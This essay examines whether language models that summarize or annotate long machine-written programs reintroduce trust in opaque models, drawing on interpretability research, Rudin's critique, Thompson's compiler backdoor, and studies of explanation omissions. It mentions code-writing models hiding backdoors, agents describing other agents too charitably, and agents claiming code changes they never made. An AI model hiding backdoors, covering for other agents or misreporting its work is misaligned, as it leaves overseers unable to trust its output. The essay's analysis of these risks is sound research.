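# Using language models to explain generated code: does it bring back trust in opaque systems?

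## What does it mean to have one model write a program and a model explain it?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text, including working computer code. It computes its answers using billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it gave one answer rather than another. This makes it an *opaque model*, meaning that reading its internal workings does not justify its outputs. An ordinary computer program is a set of written instructions that a person with enough time and skill can follow. People may therefore be able to use an opaque model without having to trust it. They ask it to write a program or a set of rules that makes a decision, such as a diagnosis or a credit decision, and then run this *synthesized program* in place of the model.

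Some synthesized programs are too long for anyone to read. A language model can serve as an *explainer* by summarizing the program, annotating it or answering a reader's questions about it. The explainer may be the model that wrote the program or a different one.

### Trusting the program instead of its author

*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a short LessWrong post by Joar Skalse (2023), describes the first half of this arrangement. Skalse starts with three ways a person can come to rely on a neural network's output. The person can check the output itself, find reasons to trust the network (for instance, by studying its internals or trying to provoke it into misbehaving), or find reasons to trust its training process. Skalse adds a fourth way, in which the uninterpretable network writes an interpretable program that produces the output.

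Skalse compared this with a mathematical proof. A reader who checks every step of a proof can accept the theorem without knowing whether the mathematician is competent or honest. But to accept that a chess move is good, one must either trust the player or play well oneself. He likened the contrast to one in complexity theory, between the class NP (roughly, problems whose solutions are easy to check once found) and larger classes that offer no such guarantee. If the network writes a readable chess program instead of choosing the move, people can check the program.

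His main example is medical advice. Developers can train and test a language model until it probably never recommends homeopathy, but they cannot test every input or read the network to rule out such a recommendation on the inputs they missed. If the model instead writes an expert system, a program made of explicit medical rules, someone might be able to check the rules and establish that no input leads the program to recommend homeopathy.

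The comparison with a proof holds only if somebody goes through the rules. Unlike a proof, an expert system is not itself an argument, so a person or a tool has to produce and check a separate argument that no path through the rules ends in homeopathy. Whether a person can do so depends on the program's *inspectability*, the property that a person can find out what it does by examining it in the time available. When the inspection succeeds, the neural network is no longer part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the reader's conclusion about the program to be justified. The trusted base still includes the reader's own reasoning and the software and hardware that run the program.

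One commenter asked how anyone would establish that the model writing the program was safe. Skalse replied that in theory nobody has to, if they can verify what it writes. But in practice, he said, people must at least be able to get the model to write code without hiding trojans or backdoors that they cannot detect. He thought this was much easier than aligning an AI system that acts on its own, because writing software is a narrow task that needs no lasting goals. Even so, the trustworthiness of the model that writes the program matters again wherever people cannot fully inspect the program.

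Other commenters doubted that the programs could exist. One argued that intelligence may be too messy for anyone to capture in readable rules. Another expected a stack of ad hoc rules to break on edge cases and to be no more robust than a small network trained for the same job. Skalse answered that the main problem with old-style expert systems was the labour of building them. IBM's Watson took a large team four years, while a fleet of language models might do a thousand subjective years of engineering in a weekend. He also pointed out that if no readable program can do a task, attempts to make a neural network's own workings fully readable must fail for that task too.

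A further comment added an explanation to the proposal. Interpretability researchers try to explain a given network. The commenter suggested asking instead for a new program that does the task about as well as the network, and an explanation of that program. This is no harder than explaining the original network, since anyone who could do that could submit the network itself as the "program", along with the explanation. The model would then have to deliver both the program and the explanation, and somebody would have to check both.

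### What models can already write

For modest tasks, the question of whether models can write such programs has an answer. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built a rule learner, CLIPPER, around a coding model. In each round the surrounding software draws a sample of labelled examples (at most 100 for tables of data), favouring those that the existing rules fail to account for, and asks the model for one more rule in the form of a small Python function. The software then scores the rule on the whole training set. If $p$ is the total weight of the positive examples that the rule covers and $q$ the total weight of the negative ones, the rule gets the weight

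$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p+\epsilon}{q+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the ratio finite. To classify a new case, the finished program adds up the weights of the rules that apply, adds a constant, and looks at the sign. No language model takes part at that stage.

The rule sets are short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the configuration, and accurate by the standards of rule learning. On five text classification tasks with 750 training examples, CLIPPER misclassified 16.4% of cases, against 26.0% for the classic algorithm whose outer loop it borrows. Some of CLIPPER's accuracy comes from the coding model's existing knowledge of the world. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of columns and categories in tabular data with meaningless identifiers, average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. They also mention that researchers at METR,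 an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with AI agents to write simple text-matching patterns for sorting messages while investigating a hacking incident that involved AI agents. The researchers could have had the agents sort the messages directly, but the same investigation had found that AI agents described other agents' conduct too charitably.

*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Skalse's medical example. It has a language model write diagnostic rules as Python functions. The model drafts a first version from summary statistics and its own medical knowledge, then makes small edits after seeing patients whom the current version misclassified. In one run on critical-care data, the first version flagged almost everybody. It caught about 95% of the positive cases but cleared only about 15% of the negative ones. The ninth revision balanced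 the two reasonably well, and the software kept it. The final program runs without the language model.

### Opaque parts inside a readable program

Some programs of this kind still use a language model. Skalse himself expected that competitive performance would probably require some uninterpretable components, at least in some domains. A commenter gave the example of a chess program that combines ordinary search with a neural network for judging positions, a combination that is easier to understand than a network that simply picks moves.

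*Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) took the mixture much further. Its programs consist of the input, a branching statement, and calls of the form LLM(x, s), which ask a language model for a prediction about the input x under a plain-language instruction s. Chained together, these form a decision tree that queries a model at every fork. The paper describes the calls as interpretable because the instructions are in ordinary language. A person can read the instructions and may well learn from them how to classify cases, but they don't determine which inputs the model will send down which branch. That depends on the network, so the program itself contains opaque parts that run every time somebody uses it.

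The telephone triage system that Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, describe has the same structure. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The system holds 314 clinical guidelines, each with a list of yes-or-no questions in order of urgency, such as whether a patient is vomiting material that contains blood. A language model picks the guideline and answers the questions from the nurse's notes, and a fixed rule then takes the most urgent question with a positive answer and returns the recommendation attached to it. On 566 invented cases the system chose the right recommendation 95% of the time, against 47% for the same language model without the guidelines. (The guidelines' publisher wrote the cases, each to test one guideline question, which favours a system that follows the guidelines.)

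A reader can establish some things about this system for all inputs. For example, it cannot return a recommendation that isn't in the selected guideline, because the model never writes the recommendation. But no one can tell from the questions which notes will lead to an ambulance.

This sort of structure need not reduce accuracy. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) compares an auditable design with a language model that works from structured rules. Recall, the share of true cases that a system catches, was 0.810 for the auditable design and 0.837 for the language model, with overlapping confidence intervals.

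### Length, and the forms an explanation can take

A set of ten rules hardly needs a model to explain it, and neither do the programs in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), which turn structured data into sentences and average 168 lines. Assuming a pace of ten lines a minute, a person could read one in about 17 minutes. Bigger tasks need longer programs. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where language models rebuild existing software, the solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the human originals. Reading 1,173 lines at the same pace would take about two hours.

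At 600 lines an hour, reading a 12,000-line program would take twenty hours, not counting time spent turning back to see how one rule affects another eight thousand lines earlier. A thousand subjective years of machine engineering would presumably produce something longer. Whether code is inspectable also depends on the time available, so an auditor with a month may be able to inspect a program that a doctor with an afternoon cannot.

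The material to be explained can also be too long for the explaining model to take in at once. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 describe generalized additive models, which make a prediction by adding up one curve for each input variable. Statistical software had fitted these models, so the language model did only the explaining. One of them, which predicted death from pneumonia, ran to 43,592 tokens (the word fragments in which language models measure text), more than the roughly 32,000 that GPT-4 could then take in at once. No single curve exceeded 2,345 tokens. Their tool, TalkToEBM, therefore showed GPT-4 one curve at a time and asked for a summary of each. When a user wanted an account of the whole model, GPT-4 worked from those summaries without seeing the curves.

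GPT-4 read single values off the curves correctly in 64 of 75 attempts. When Bordt and colleagues swapped "male" and "female" in a model of survival on the *Titanic*, GPT-4's description changed to match, which is some evidence that it was reading the curve rather than recalling history. They still warned that nothing guarantees a truthful answer, and advised readers to treat the descriptions as suggestions.

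TalkToEBM offered two forms of explanation. A *summary* is a much shorter text that a reader can use in place of the program. In *question answering*, the explainer replies to questions the reader chooses. The third form, *annotation*, attaches a remark to a particular line, rule or function, usually as a comment in the code. In the medical programs of Xu and colleagues, every branch has a short English rationale written by the model that wrote the rule. Their software checks that each program has valid syntax and loads, but not that the medical rationale is correct. Unlike a summary, an annotation at least keeps the code it describes in view.

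An explanation in any of these forms is *faithful* if everything in it is true of what the program does, whatever the program's author intended. If a line of code lowers urgency for high blood pressure, a comment above it that reads "raise urgency for high blood pressure" is unfaithful, even if that is what the author intended. An *omission* is a fact about the program that matters to the reader but is missing from the explanation. A faithful explanation can have many omissions, because faithfulness depends only on what the explanation contains.

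### A triage program and three claims about it

Suppose that a language model has written a medical triage program of 12,000 lines for a hospital's telephone service. A nurse enters the caller's age, symptoms, blood pressure and medical history, and the program returns an urgency level and some advice. It makes no calls to a language model. Nobody at the hospital has read it through. The medical director has to decide whether to use it, and goes by an explainer's description, so that the hospital may be relying on an opaque model after all. The description includes three claims:

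- **Claim A:** The program never recommends homeopathy.
- **Claim B:** The program raises the urgency level when systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two readings) exceeds 180.
- **Claim C:** The program treats older patients fairly.

Claim A covers all inputs, so a single caller who gets homeopathic advice would disprove it, but no practical number of test calls without such advice could prove it. Examining the program's structure might. If all the advice comes from a fixed list of 300 sentences, someone can read the list in an hour. Checking is harder if the program assembles its advice from fragments or copies in text that the nurse has typed.

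Claim B concerns one rule, but finding the line that compares blood pressure with 180 isn't enough to confirm it. A caller may already be at the highest level, or later code may lower the level again and cancel the rule's effect. Once somebody has decided what B means in such cases, it is a *checkable claim*, a statement about the program precise enough for a test, a tool or a proof to show it true or false. One could test B by entering two callers who differ only in having readings of 180 and 181, and comparing the results. Claim A is also checkable, given a list of what counts as homeopathy.

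Claim C is too vague to check. "Fairly" could mean that two callers who differ only in age get the same urgency level, or that the older caller gets a higher one because the same symptoms are more dangerous at 80 than at 30. No program can do both for the same pair of callers, and the description does not specify which meaning is intended, if either is. Until someone makes C more definite, neither a test nor a complete reading of the 12,000 lines could show that it is false.

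## Does the explanation put the reader back to trusting an opaque model?

The hospital in the triage example chose a program so that it would not have to trust a language model. Its medical director now believes things about that program because a language model produced a description of it. The worry can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. The program deserves trust because a person can check what it does.
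2. The program is too long for the person to read.
3. The person therefore believes the explainer's description of the program.
4. The explainer is an opaque model.
5. Nobody checks the statements in the description.

Therefore, the person's belief about the program rests on an opaque model.

The conclusion follows from the last three premises alone, and the first explains why the conclusion would matter. A hospital could also trust the program because it had handled 100,000 calls without a serious mistake, but it could trust a language model for the same reason. The program's advantage over a language model is that people can examine the program, and the director hasn't done that by believing a description of it.

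### The older dispute over explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a related argument about an earlier way of explaining *black boxes*, models that are too complicated for anyone to understand or that their owners keep secret. Researchers would fit a second, simpler model to imitate the black box's predictions and call the imitation an explanation.

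Rudin argued that explanations from a model that imitates a black box "must be wrong", because if the imitation matched the black box on every input, people could use the imitation and discard the black box. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot trust it. The user also has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

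Even a very close imitation can mislead people about how the original works. Rudin's example was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thought it entirely possible that COMPAS did not depend on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an imitation can use race in place of them.

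Her claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that predict the output for every input, so it does not extend to descriptions of programs, which can be true without reproducing the program. For example, "The program never recommends homeopathy" is either true or false of the whole 12,000-line program. The confusion over race is also easier to clear up with the code, because someone can look for any lines that read a person's race and see what they do with it.

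Her point about not knowing which explanations are wrong carries over in full. Suppose that the description of the triage program contains 40 statements, that each has a 95% chance of being true, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 40 are true is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13.$$

At 99% accuracy per statement, the chance that the whole description is correct is still only about 0.67. Such a description may be good enough for decisions where a mistake does little harm, but Rudin was writing about decisions on parole and medical treatment.

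Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, were much more hopeful. Language models can describe complicated patterns in ordinary language, and users can ask follow-up questions. In interviews, physicians and policymakers said they strongly preferred being able to do so. An explanation can also be split into many separate model calls, so that people can audit each one. Singh and colleagues thought language models might eventually offer explanations that reliably convey "extremely complex information to us all".

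They nevertheless named hallucination, meaning incorrect or baseless explanations, as the first challenge, and wrote that reliability problems hold back all explanations by language models. In one line of research they cite, models often gave explanations that seemed correct but were inconsistent with their own answers to related questions.

So both sides think an unreliable explanation is dangerous when the stakes are high. They disagree more about whether people can avoid needing one. Rudin's advice to use thirty rules is clearly better if thirty rules can do the triage. But if the job needs 12,000 lines, refusing every explanation leaves the director with a program that nobody understands.

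### Reading less than the whole program

Rudin's work also gives a reason to doubt the second premise, that the program is too long to read, because a shorter program might work as well. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, repeat her proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

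A hospital could apply the same rule to program length and ask for proof that no shorter program would do. But Rudin's evidence comes mainly from structured data with meaningful variables, such as ages and counts. It is less clear that three rules, or even three hundred, could cover everything callers report to a triage nurse.

Even if the program has to be long, the director may not have to read all of it. For the claim about homeopathy, reading the 300 sentences of advice may be enough, if the program has no other source of advice. To confirm the rule about blood pressure, someone has to find every place where the program sets or changes the urgency level. If there are 40 such places and each requires reading 15 lines, that is 600 lines, or an hour's reading at ten lines a minute. A text search will find these places if the code always refers to the urgency level by name, but it will miss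 any where the code changes the level indirectly, such as through a general routine that can update any field in the caller's record.

The director could ask the explainer to find the relevant places instead. If it lists twelve, the director can read them all and learn what they do, but that doesn't rule out a thirteenth. The director is still trusting the explainer to have found every relevant place.

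An explanation can also be useful to a reader who does not believe it, which is an objection to the third premise. If the explanation is that line 8,214 lowers the urgency level for callers over 80, the director can have someone read line 8,214 and the code around it. The explanation then works as an index to the code, and a wrong entry wastes a few minutes.

This works well for reports of faults, because a fault is usually in a specific part of the code. But it works badly for reassurance, which is mostly what a director needs when deciding whether to use a program. No single line shows that the program *never* recommends homeopathy, because that claim depends on every line that could produce advice.

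People also don't automatically believe language models' explanations of code. *The Case for Vibe Modeling* (2026) is a paper on having language models produce higher-level models of software, such as descriptions of its structure and behaviour, for people to review. It includes a survey about reconstructing such a model from generated code to understand and verify the code. The most common reasons for distrust were that the language model lacks knowledge of the specific context (11 responses) and may oversimplify complex problems (9). Concerns that explanations may sound convincing without being correct, and that they may omit important details or edge cases, drew eight responses each. This doubt is sensible, but a reader who can't resolve it must either reject the description and learn nothing from it or accept it without knowing whether it is correct.

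### Compilers and colleagues

Another reply to the argument is that people already depend on things they have not inspected. Somebody who reads all 12,000 lines of the triage program still has to trust the *compiler*, the program that translates source code into the binary instructions a computer runs, and almost nobody reads compilers.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, shows how far this dependence goes. Thompson starts from the fact that the C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use the old compiler to build the new one. Suppose they want the compiler to recognize a new symbol for the vertical tab character, whose code number is 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source, build the compiler and install it. They can then replace the number in the source with the symbol, because the installed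 compiler already translates it. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler will still translate the symbol correctly.

Thompson used the same trick to hide a backdoor:

1. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted code that accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
2. He added a second change, which recognized the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into the new compiler.
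3. He built this compiler, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source.

From then on, innocent-looking compiler source produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program. Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects people from untrusted code. He could have attacked an assembler, a loader or the hardware's microcode in the same way, and such attacks get harder to detect at lower levels.

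Reading a program therefore still leaves some software to be trusted, such as the compiler. But this is a poor argument for trusting an explainer, because the two differ. The programming language's definition fixes what a compiled program should do, so a single program that behaves otherwise can reveal a compiler bug. An English summary has no such definition behind it, and may be as vague as the claim about fairness to older patients. Compilers are also tested whenever people run compiled programs, since some faults show up as crashes or wrong results, whereas a false summary doesn't cause a crash. Finally, people can expect a compiler to translate the same source in the same way tomorrow, but Singh and colleagues warn that a minor change in the wording of a request can completely change the substance of a language model's answer.

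The explainer is safer in one respect than Thompson's compiler, which changed what the login program did and left no trace in the source. A false description doesn't change the triage program, and anyone who reads the source can find the contradiction.

Thompson's attack has a closer counterpart in the model that writes the program. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) compares a coding model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with a compiler binary. Both are opaque, and an outside party updates them. A compromise in the weights could spread unnoticed into every program the model writes. The paper recommends fixing the model's version and keeping full logs of its work. A hospital could do the same with an explainer, and would then know which model produced each description, but not whether the description was true.

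People also trust documentation that colleagues write, and a colleague's mind is no easier to inspect than a neural network. The subtitle of Thompson's lecture suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it contains no trojans. A hospital can ask a programmer what she checked, hold her responsible for a false statement, and learn over the years which mistakes she tends to make. Some of this is possible with language models, since researchers can measure how often an explainer is right about similar programs. A good enough record could make it reasonable to believe an unchecked statement. But the trusted base would still include the explainer and the assumption that this program resembles the ones researchers tested it on.

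### A program stays available for checking

The fifth premise is that nobody checks the statements. Even if nobody has yet, the program stays fixed, and anyone with a copy can run it. A sceptic can test the blood-pressure rule on a pair of callers without the explainer's cooperation, even years later, as long as someone has kept the same version.

This makes a false statement riskier for whoever publishes it, and lets a regulator or an injured patient's lawyer establish what the program did. But it requires access to the program. The owner can keep the program secret, as happened with COMPAS, and outsiders then have little more to go on than they would with a neural network. It also doesn't protect patients who call before anyone finds the error. If the description wrongly rules out homeopathic advice, a caller may be the first to discover the mistake, by receiving that advice.

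Checking a few statements gives some information about the others. Suppose that four of the description's 40 statements are false and the director has somebody check ten at random. The chance of finding at least one false statement is

$$1-\frac{\binom{36}{10}}{\binom{40}{10}} \approx 0.70.$$

If only one of the 40 claims is false, the chance of finding it falls to 25%. Random checks are therefore a decent way to find out that an explainer is careless, but they will probably miss a single dangerous mistake. Somebody has to check each claim that really matters.

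### Explaining the network directly

If people must rely on a model's description anyway, they might skip the program, run the neural network itself and ask for an explanation of how it works. Interpretability researchers have worked on this for years. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the optimistic view. The essay's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers had found almost no easily interpreted neurons in the last layer of one well-known image network. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the network's design raised the share to 99–100%, with no change in its size or training data.

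If he is right, the fourth premise may eventually fail, because explainers would no longer be opaque. But knowing what individual neurons respond to is far from enough to confirm that a model's sentence about line 8,214 is correct, and reading the line would be a much easier way to check.

Some leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes such a move at Google DeepMind, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so people may catch fewer problems by reading the models' output. A full account of a network's mechanisms has proved hard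 to obtain, but translating internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic uses monitors based on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do the translation. An *activation* is a list of numbers that records a network's internal state at some point in its processing. One copy of the network, the verbalizer, turns the activation $h$ into a short English text. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the numbers, producing an estimate $\hat h$. Training rewards both for making the estimate close to the original. The usual score is

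$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average every time. The versions for three Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8.

This procedure does not directly reward true explanations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) base an objection on this that closely resembles the argument about code. For example, an explanation might read "this state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation, in which case the second half could be false without lowering the score. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the method brings back the problem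 it was meant to solve, because people again depend on explanations that nobody has verified.

Later work supports part of this worry. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that with more training, the explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. A different training signal limited the increase in unsupported details while keeping the gains. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reduced the number of false claims, and found that long training could make the explanations worse for some auditing tasks.

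Šekrst and Geld prefer to test an explanation by *intervention*, changing the state it describes and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers had evidence that an internal feature for Texas led to this answer. When they suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". To find the features, they had to train a substitute network with more readable parts and then put considerable human effort into each question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also backed their main findings with other methods. But Šekrst and Geld point out that such confirmation is hardest to get in the cases that matter most, such as a hidden objective in a model that people are using, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

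Intervening on a program can be as simple as editing a line. If an explainer attributes a caller's lower urgency level to line 8,214, a programmer can delete that line, run the program again for the same caller and compare the results. The programmer is changing the instructions that produce the advice, so the test doesn't need a readable substitute for them. An unchecked explanation of code deserves no more belief than an unchecked explanation of an activation, but it is far easier to check.

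### What has to work correctly

These differences affect the trusted base. Suppose the director concludes that the triage service never recommends homeopathy, and nobody has checked this independently. The table lists what must work correctly in each of three arrangements for this conclusion to be justified. All three also depend on hardware and ordinary software, including any compiler.

| What the hospital runs | Opaque model in the trusted base | When that model has to be right |
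|---|---|---|
| A language model that answers callers directly | The model that answers | On every call |
| A program that nobody has read | The model that wrote the program | When it writes or changes the program |
| A program that the director knows only through an explanation | The explainer | When it describes the program, and again after every change |

The second arrangement is already an improvement on the first. The program applies the same instructions to every caller, and a caller can't use clever wording to get a new answer from a language model, because none is running. The hospital can also test the exact program it will use. But it still has to trust that the author didn't put a homeopathic remedy somewhere in the 12,000 lines of code.

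In the third arrangement, the director no longer needs to trust the author on this point. If the explainer's statement is true of the program, it doesn't matter whether the author was careless or malicious. The director has to trust the explainer instead, which is a gain only if the explainer is more reliable on this question than the author was. If one model both writes and explains the program, the hospital is trusting the same model twice. On anything the description doesn't mention, the director is no better off than with an unread program.

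Once someone has properly checked a statement, belief in it depends on the check instead of the explainer. The argument therefore shows only that if nobody checks a statement, belief in it rests on an opaque model. This has to be settled one statement at a time. The director might be justified in believing that the program never recommends homeopathy, because a pharmacist has read the 300 sentences and a programmer has confirmed that the program can output nothing else. For the rule about blood pressure, the director might still be relying on the explainer alone.

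## What can an accurate explanation of a long program leave out?

If somebody checks every statement in the description of the triage program and finds them all true, the director no longer has to trust the explainer about any of them. But the program's 12,000 lines do many things the description doesn't mention, and a description can mislead its reader about a program even when every statement in it is true.

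### Lies, half-truths and silence

Courts have had to sort out these cases in securities law, because investors mostly know a company through its own descriptions. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a company that stored a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. A United Nations agency had adopted a 0.5% limit for ships' fuel, to apply by 2020, and the company's offering documents did not discuss it. When the company later announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell 41%. The investors sued under a rule that forbids both false statements about important facts and half-truths, which are true but leave out something the reader needs to avoid being misled. The Court held that the rule does not cover pure omissions, where a company says nothing on a subject.

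Descriptions of programs can fail in the same ways. "The program asks every caller about chest pain" is false if the program skips callers under 30. If the program asks everyone but ignores the answers from callers under 30, the statement is a half-truth, because readers will assume that all the answers count. And if the program assumes a blood pressure of 120 whenever the nurse leaves that field blank, leaving this out of the description is a pure omission. Checking whether each statement is true would catch only the false one.

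False statements and omissions are both common. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) classifies 432 cases in which an AI agent's description of its own code change did not fully match the code. In 45.4% of them the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written notes from medical consultations, where omissions were more common, making up 54% to 86% of all errors.

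Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how badly a nearly accurate explanation can mislead. They built a set of rules to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The rules used race and gender, the two features the law students in the study most wanted such a system to ignore. Software then produced a second set of rules to explain the first. These rules were barred from using race or gender, and they favoured features the students approved of, such as earlier failures to appear in court. This explanation gave the same prediction as the original for 98.2% of defendants in a test set.

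Among students who saw the original rules, 9.1% said they would trust the system enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the explanation instead. The 41 students were split among four versions, so each percentage comes from about ten people, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match the original perfectly and still mislead, so closing the remaining 1.8% would not have solved the problem. Suppose that two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal for everyone in the population. The original answers yes when $x_2 \ge 0$, but according to the explanation it answers yes when $x_1 \ge 0$. The explanation predicts every answer correctly, because it could be wrong only about a person whose two features differed, and the population contains no such person. But if readers approve of using $x_1$ and object to using $x_2$,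 the explanation hides the use of $x_2$ from them.

### How many programs share a summary

Any short description of a long program has to leave a lot out. Suppose that writing a program involves 2,000 independent yes-or-no design choices, such as whether to ask about chest pain and whether to treat a blank reading as normal. There are then $2^{2000}$ possible programs. A summary of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 is one of

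$$10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400} \approx 2^{1329}$$

sequences of words. On average, then, at least $2^{2000}/2^{1329} = 2^{671}$ programs share each summary, a number with 202 digits. The true figure is much higher, because most sequences of 100 words are nonsense.

There would be enough 151-word sequences to give every program its own, but they would be code numbers spelled out in words, so nobody could learn anything from reading them. In ordinary English, settling one choice might take ten words. A 100-word summary would then settle ten choices and leave 1,990 open, and a complete description would need 20,000 words.

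Real programs are more predictable than this. Their design choices depend on one another, so one sentence can specify many of them. "All urgency thresholds follow the national guideline" might specify a hundred for a reader who has the guideline. Readers can also fill gaps using what they know about similar programs. A programmer who learns that some code is a merge sort, a standard method of putting a list in order, already knows most of what it does.

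This works until the program departs from the usual pattern, as a faulty program often does. Some of the summaries in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) were so general that they fitted a program equally well before and after a deliberate change to its logic.

### Who decides what is relevant?

The director may not need all 2,000 facts. If only 50 of the choices affect whether the hospital should use the program, a 500-word summary could cover those and omit the other 1,950 without harm. This is a good reply to the counting argument, which measures how much a summary leaves out but not whether any of it matters.

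But if the explainer picks the 50, the director is trusting an opaque model's judgement of what matters, and checking the resulting statements doesn't test that judgement. Fox and colleagues found that such judgements can be very inconsistent. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details from medical consultations, their agreement was 0.177 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.662 when models graded with a written rubric, but this comparison used a different pair of models and different details.

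The hospital could likewise list what every description must cover, such as blank fields, children, pregnancy, and any rule that lowers urgency. American securities regulations similarly require companies to report known trends that are likely to affect their sales. Such a list would make it easy to spot a description that left out blank fields, but it would cover only the subjects the hospital had thought of.

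Asking only for accuracy could make omissions worse, because an explainer can avoid false statements by saying less. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models 15 questions about real code and scored false statements and omissions separately. Of the four models that gave the fewest answers containing false statements, one had the best overall score. The other three scored lower, mostly because they left out relevant information.

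### Asking questions instead

Readers who can ask questions can decide for themselves what is relevant. The director can ask what the program does with a blank blood-pressure field instead of relying on the explainer to mention it, but has to think of the question first.

Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six of their participants an interactive version of the explanation, which let them ask, for instance, how the system treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the system, compared with 88% of those who saw the misleading explanation. Six people is a very small sample, and the researchers had already asked them which features such a system should not use, so they knew what to look for.

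People who know less may ask fewer questions. In *To Ask A Question, One Must Know Enough*, Miyake and Norman (1978) had 60 students learn a computer text editor from either an easy or a hard manual, and recorded the questions they asked aloud. Half of the students had first trained briefly on a related editor. With the easy manual, untrained students asked about an average of 15.1 concepts and trained students about 5.9. With the hard manual, untrained students asked about 12.5 and trained students about 15.3. This reversal was statistically significant, but the untrained students with the hard manual still asked plenty of questions, and the experiment doesn't show whether they asked the ones that mattered.

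In *Code Compass* (2024), a study of people working with unfamiliar code, one programmer consulted a language model only after spending most of the session exploring the code and becoming confident about what to ask. A medical director can't prepare like this without reading the program. The director could ask, "What else should I know?", but then the model again selects what is relevant.

### Noticing that something is missing

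Perhaps a careful reader, or a second model, could spot the gaps in an explanation. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people and models find flaws in reasoning in *Critical or Compliant?*. They used step-by-step reasoning about whether the conduct in a picture was morally acceptable, rather than explanations of code. Each of 800 people saw one picture, one chain of reasoning and one verdict, and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some chains were sound. In others, the researchers had removed a step that the verdict depended on, introduced a contradiction, or added a detail with no basis in the picture.

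Park and colleagues also gave the task to six models. Depending on the model, they detected 30% to 68% of missing steps, 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details. In a further test, Park and colleagues varied the instructions. The table gives the share of chains that people reported as flawed, and the share that a model reported as flawed under each set of instructions.

| Reasoning | People | Model asked about errors in general | Model given definitions of the flaws | Model told to look for a missing premise |
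|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (false alarms) | 15.5% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 79% | 90% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 75% | 98% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 82% | 99% | 80% |

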